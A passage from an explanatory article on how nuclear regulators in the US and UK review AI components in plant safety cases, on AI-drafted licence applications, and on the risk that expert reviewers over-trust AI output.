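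However, scaling the review to how much a design relies on people has a weakness. Under the draft, an application for a design that depends little on human action may focus on the analyses that support this limited role. If those analyses omit AI failures, they also omit the human actions needed to recover from them. The design then appears to need its operators less than it does, and the NRC may review their tasks less closely. Reviewers could guard against this by asking the applicant to repeat the analysis assuming that the AI component is wrong.

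The NRC has also updated its guidelines for reviewing displays and controls in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026).

### The British approach

British law requires plant operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but it doesn't prescribe a detailed method. An operator must explain in a written safety case how it has met this requirement, and the regulator, ONR, judges the argument. Whether a guide mentions a technician therefore matters less to a British operator than whether its whole case for the AI is convincing.

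"Reasonably practicable" would be a demanding test for the feedwater network, because a plant's operating company can normally reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The company already owns the previous controller, so it would need a very good reason not to keep it as a backup.

The flexibility doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Until researchers compile the collection of AI pathologies that Adelard recommended to ONR, a British operator and its regulator could disagree about whether a safety case is complete, much as an American applicant and reviewer could. The joint paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gives both countries shared principles but no specific regulatory steps.

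Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise on AI monitoring similarly saw considerable value in using AI for real-time monitoring but found that justifying it technically remains a challenge, Nuclear News reported. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough when the safety consequences are high.

### Are flexible rules enough?

In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented the working group's results, called the agency's regulations "fairly flexible enough" for AI. The argument is that most regulations specify a result that a plant must achieve whatever technology it uses, such as a completed test or a working safety function. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that the Nuclear Energy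 Institute, which represents the US industry, also argued for a flexible framework at the NRC workshop.

The fast pace of AI development is another argument against new regulations, because a regulation written for today's models could be out of date by the time it took effect. The three regulators, quoted by MeriTalk, call that pace "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry.

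But Dennis added that verifying whether an AI system is explainable enough to meet the existing standards is more complicated, and that few agreed industry standards exist to help. A regulation can permit AI without specifying how much evidence is enough. Suppose an applicant reports that a network passed 30,000 simulated cases. The regulation may not specify whether the cases must come from a different simulator than the training data, or whether the count restarts after retraining, so two reviewers could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

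The regulations strictly require physics-based models in two areas, emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), so a purely learned model would not satisfy them. This restriction still seems justified, because Jeong and colleagues' learned imitation of an accident simulator sometimes failed outright.

Existing rules are probably adequate where conventional equipment limits what the AI can do, because reviewers already know how to assess that equipment. They are less adequate for an AI that advises the control room crew. The NRC should at least specify which tests are required after the AI is retrained, which readings must reach the crew without passing through the AI, and how the PRA should treat wrong advice. It could do this in guidance, since a binding regulation would be hard to write while there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that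 the AI fails.

At the 2024 workshop, companies asked the NRC to consider "regulatory sandboxes", in which the agency and industry would work through safety-related uses of AI together. Such sandboxes could supply some of the missing evidence, particularly if participants had to publish failures as well as successes.

### AI that writes the safety analysis

AI can also affect a plant's safety before anyone installs it there, if engineers use it to write the documents that justify the design. In a US Energy Department demonstration, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The work usually takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The partners were Idaho and Argonne national laboratories, Microsoft, the software company Everstar and the NRC.

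Applicants and the NRC are under pressure to work faster. An executive order gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compares that limit with the seven years and $500 million associated with NuScale's small reactor around 2020. His team analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95 percent of interactions between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that blocked progress.

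That finding suggests that AI could save a great deal of time on routine exchanges, but it doesn't show that 95 percent of the exchanges were unnecessary. A reviewer often has to ask a question to learn that there is no problem, and nobody knows in advance which exchanges will be in the other 5 percent.

Guerra and Khlaaf, who wrote the AI Now Institute's report, object that licensing should produce more than a document. Engineers are also supposed to reason about the plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A language model that drafts the text does none of this for them. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a tiny mistake can have serious consequences, and that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data could help spread nuclear weapons.

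They call claims of faster licensing unsubstantiated. The demonstration now provides some evidence that AI can speed up drafting, but it started from a finished safety analysis, so people had presumably done much of the reasoning already. Their objection is stronger when AI drafts the analysis itself. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the first large PRA, published by the NRC in 1975, overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. A model trained on past safety documents may repeat their omissions. Since those documents rarely discuss AI components, the model could easily draft a PRA that has no event for an AI failure.

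FedScoop gives no error count for the 208 pages. Suppose each page contains 20 checkable statements and one in 200 is wrong. The document would then contain about 21 errors. If the applicant's engineers catch 90 percent of them, about two remain, and if NRC reviewers independently catch 90 percent of the rest, an average of about 0.2 remain. But if both groups rely on AI tools that overlook the same errors, the second check may catch almost none of those that remain.

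### Do expert reviewers catch the errors?

In defense of these tools, Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, says that subject experts are present throughout and that "we're always validating, always looking at the outputs". Carusone says the NRC wants its staff to learn how to challenge an AI's result and when human judgement must prevail.

Stein doubts that checking works as well as this suggests. He argues that the NRC has strong guidance for judging how plants divide work between people and machines but has not applied the same rigor to its own reviews. Because nuclear regulators have only begun to use AI, his evidence comes mainly from other fields. In several medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases after receiving automated advice.

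In one randomised study that he cites, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased AI without explanations. If these figures applied to safety reviews, AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 20 to 28 percent of its outputs were misleading. That supports the defenders' case, but an average is a poor measure for a licence application because a single missed error could matter more than many routine improvements.

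Safety reviewers have some advantages over clinicians and control room crews. They have months to think, several people examine the same application, and they must write down their reasons. Stein accepts this but warns that after two years of good results from AI, reviewers may stop opening the source documents and lose the skill to review without it. Each may also assume that a colleague has checked the output. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed.

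Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion on any conclusion that matters to safety before seeing the AI's answer. He also recommends that named individuals be responsible for each judgement and that staff regularly do some reviews without AI. He suggests secretly inserting errors into documents to see how many the reviewers find.

Such a test would measure how well experts check, replacing the assurance that they always do. It would need to be fairly large, because if reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true detection rate would still run from about 68 to 99 percent. The NRC should also repeat the test over several years, because reviewers who are new to a tool are likely to check it more carefully than those who have learned to trust it.
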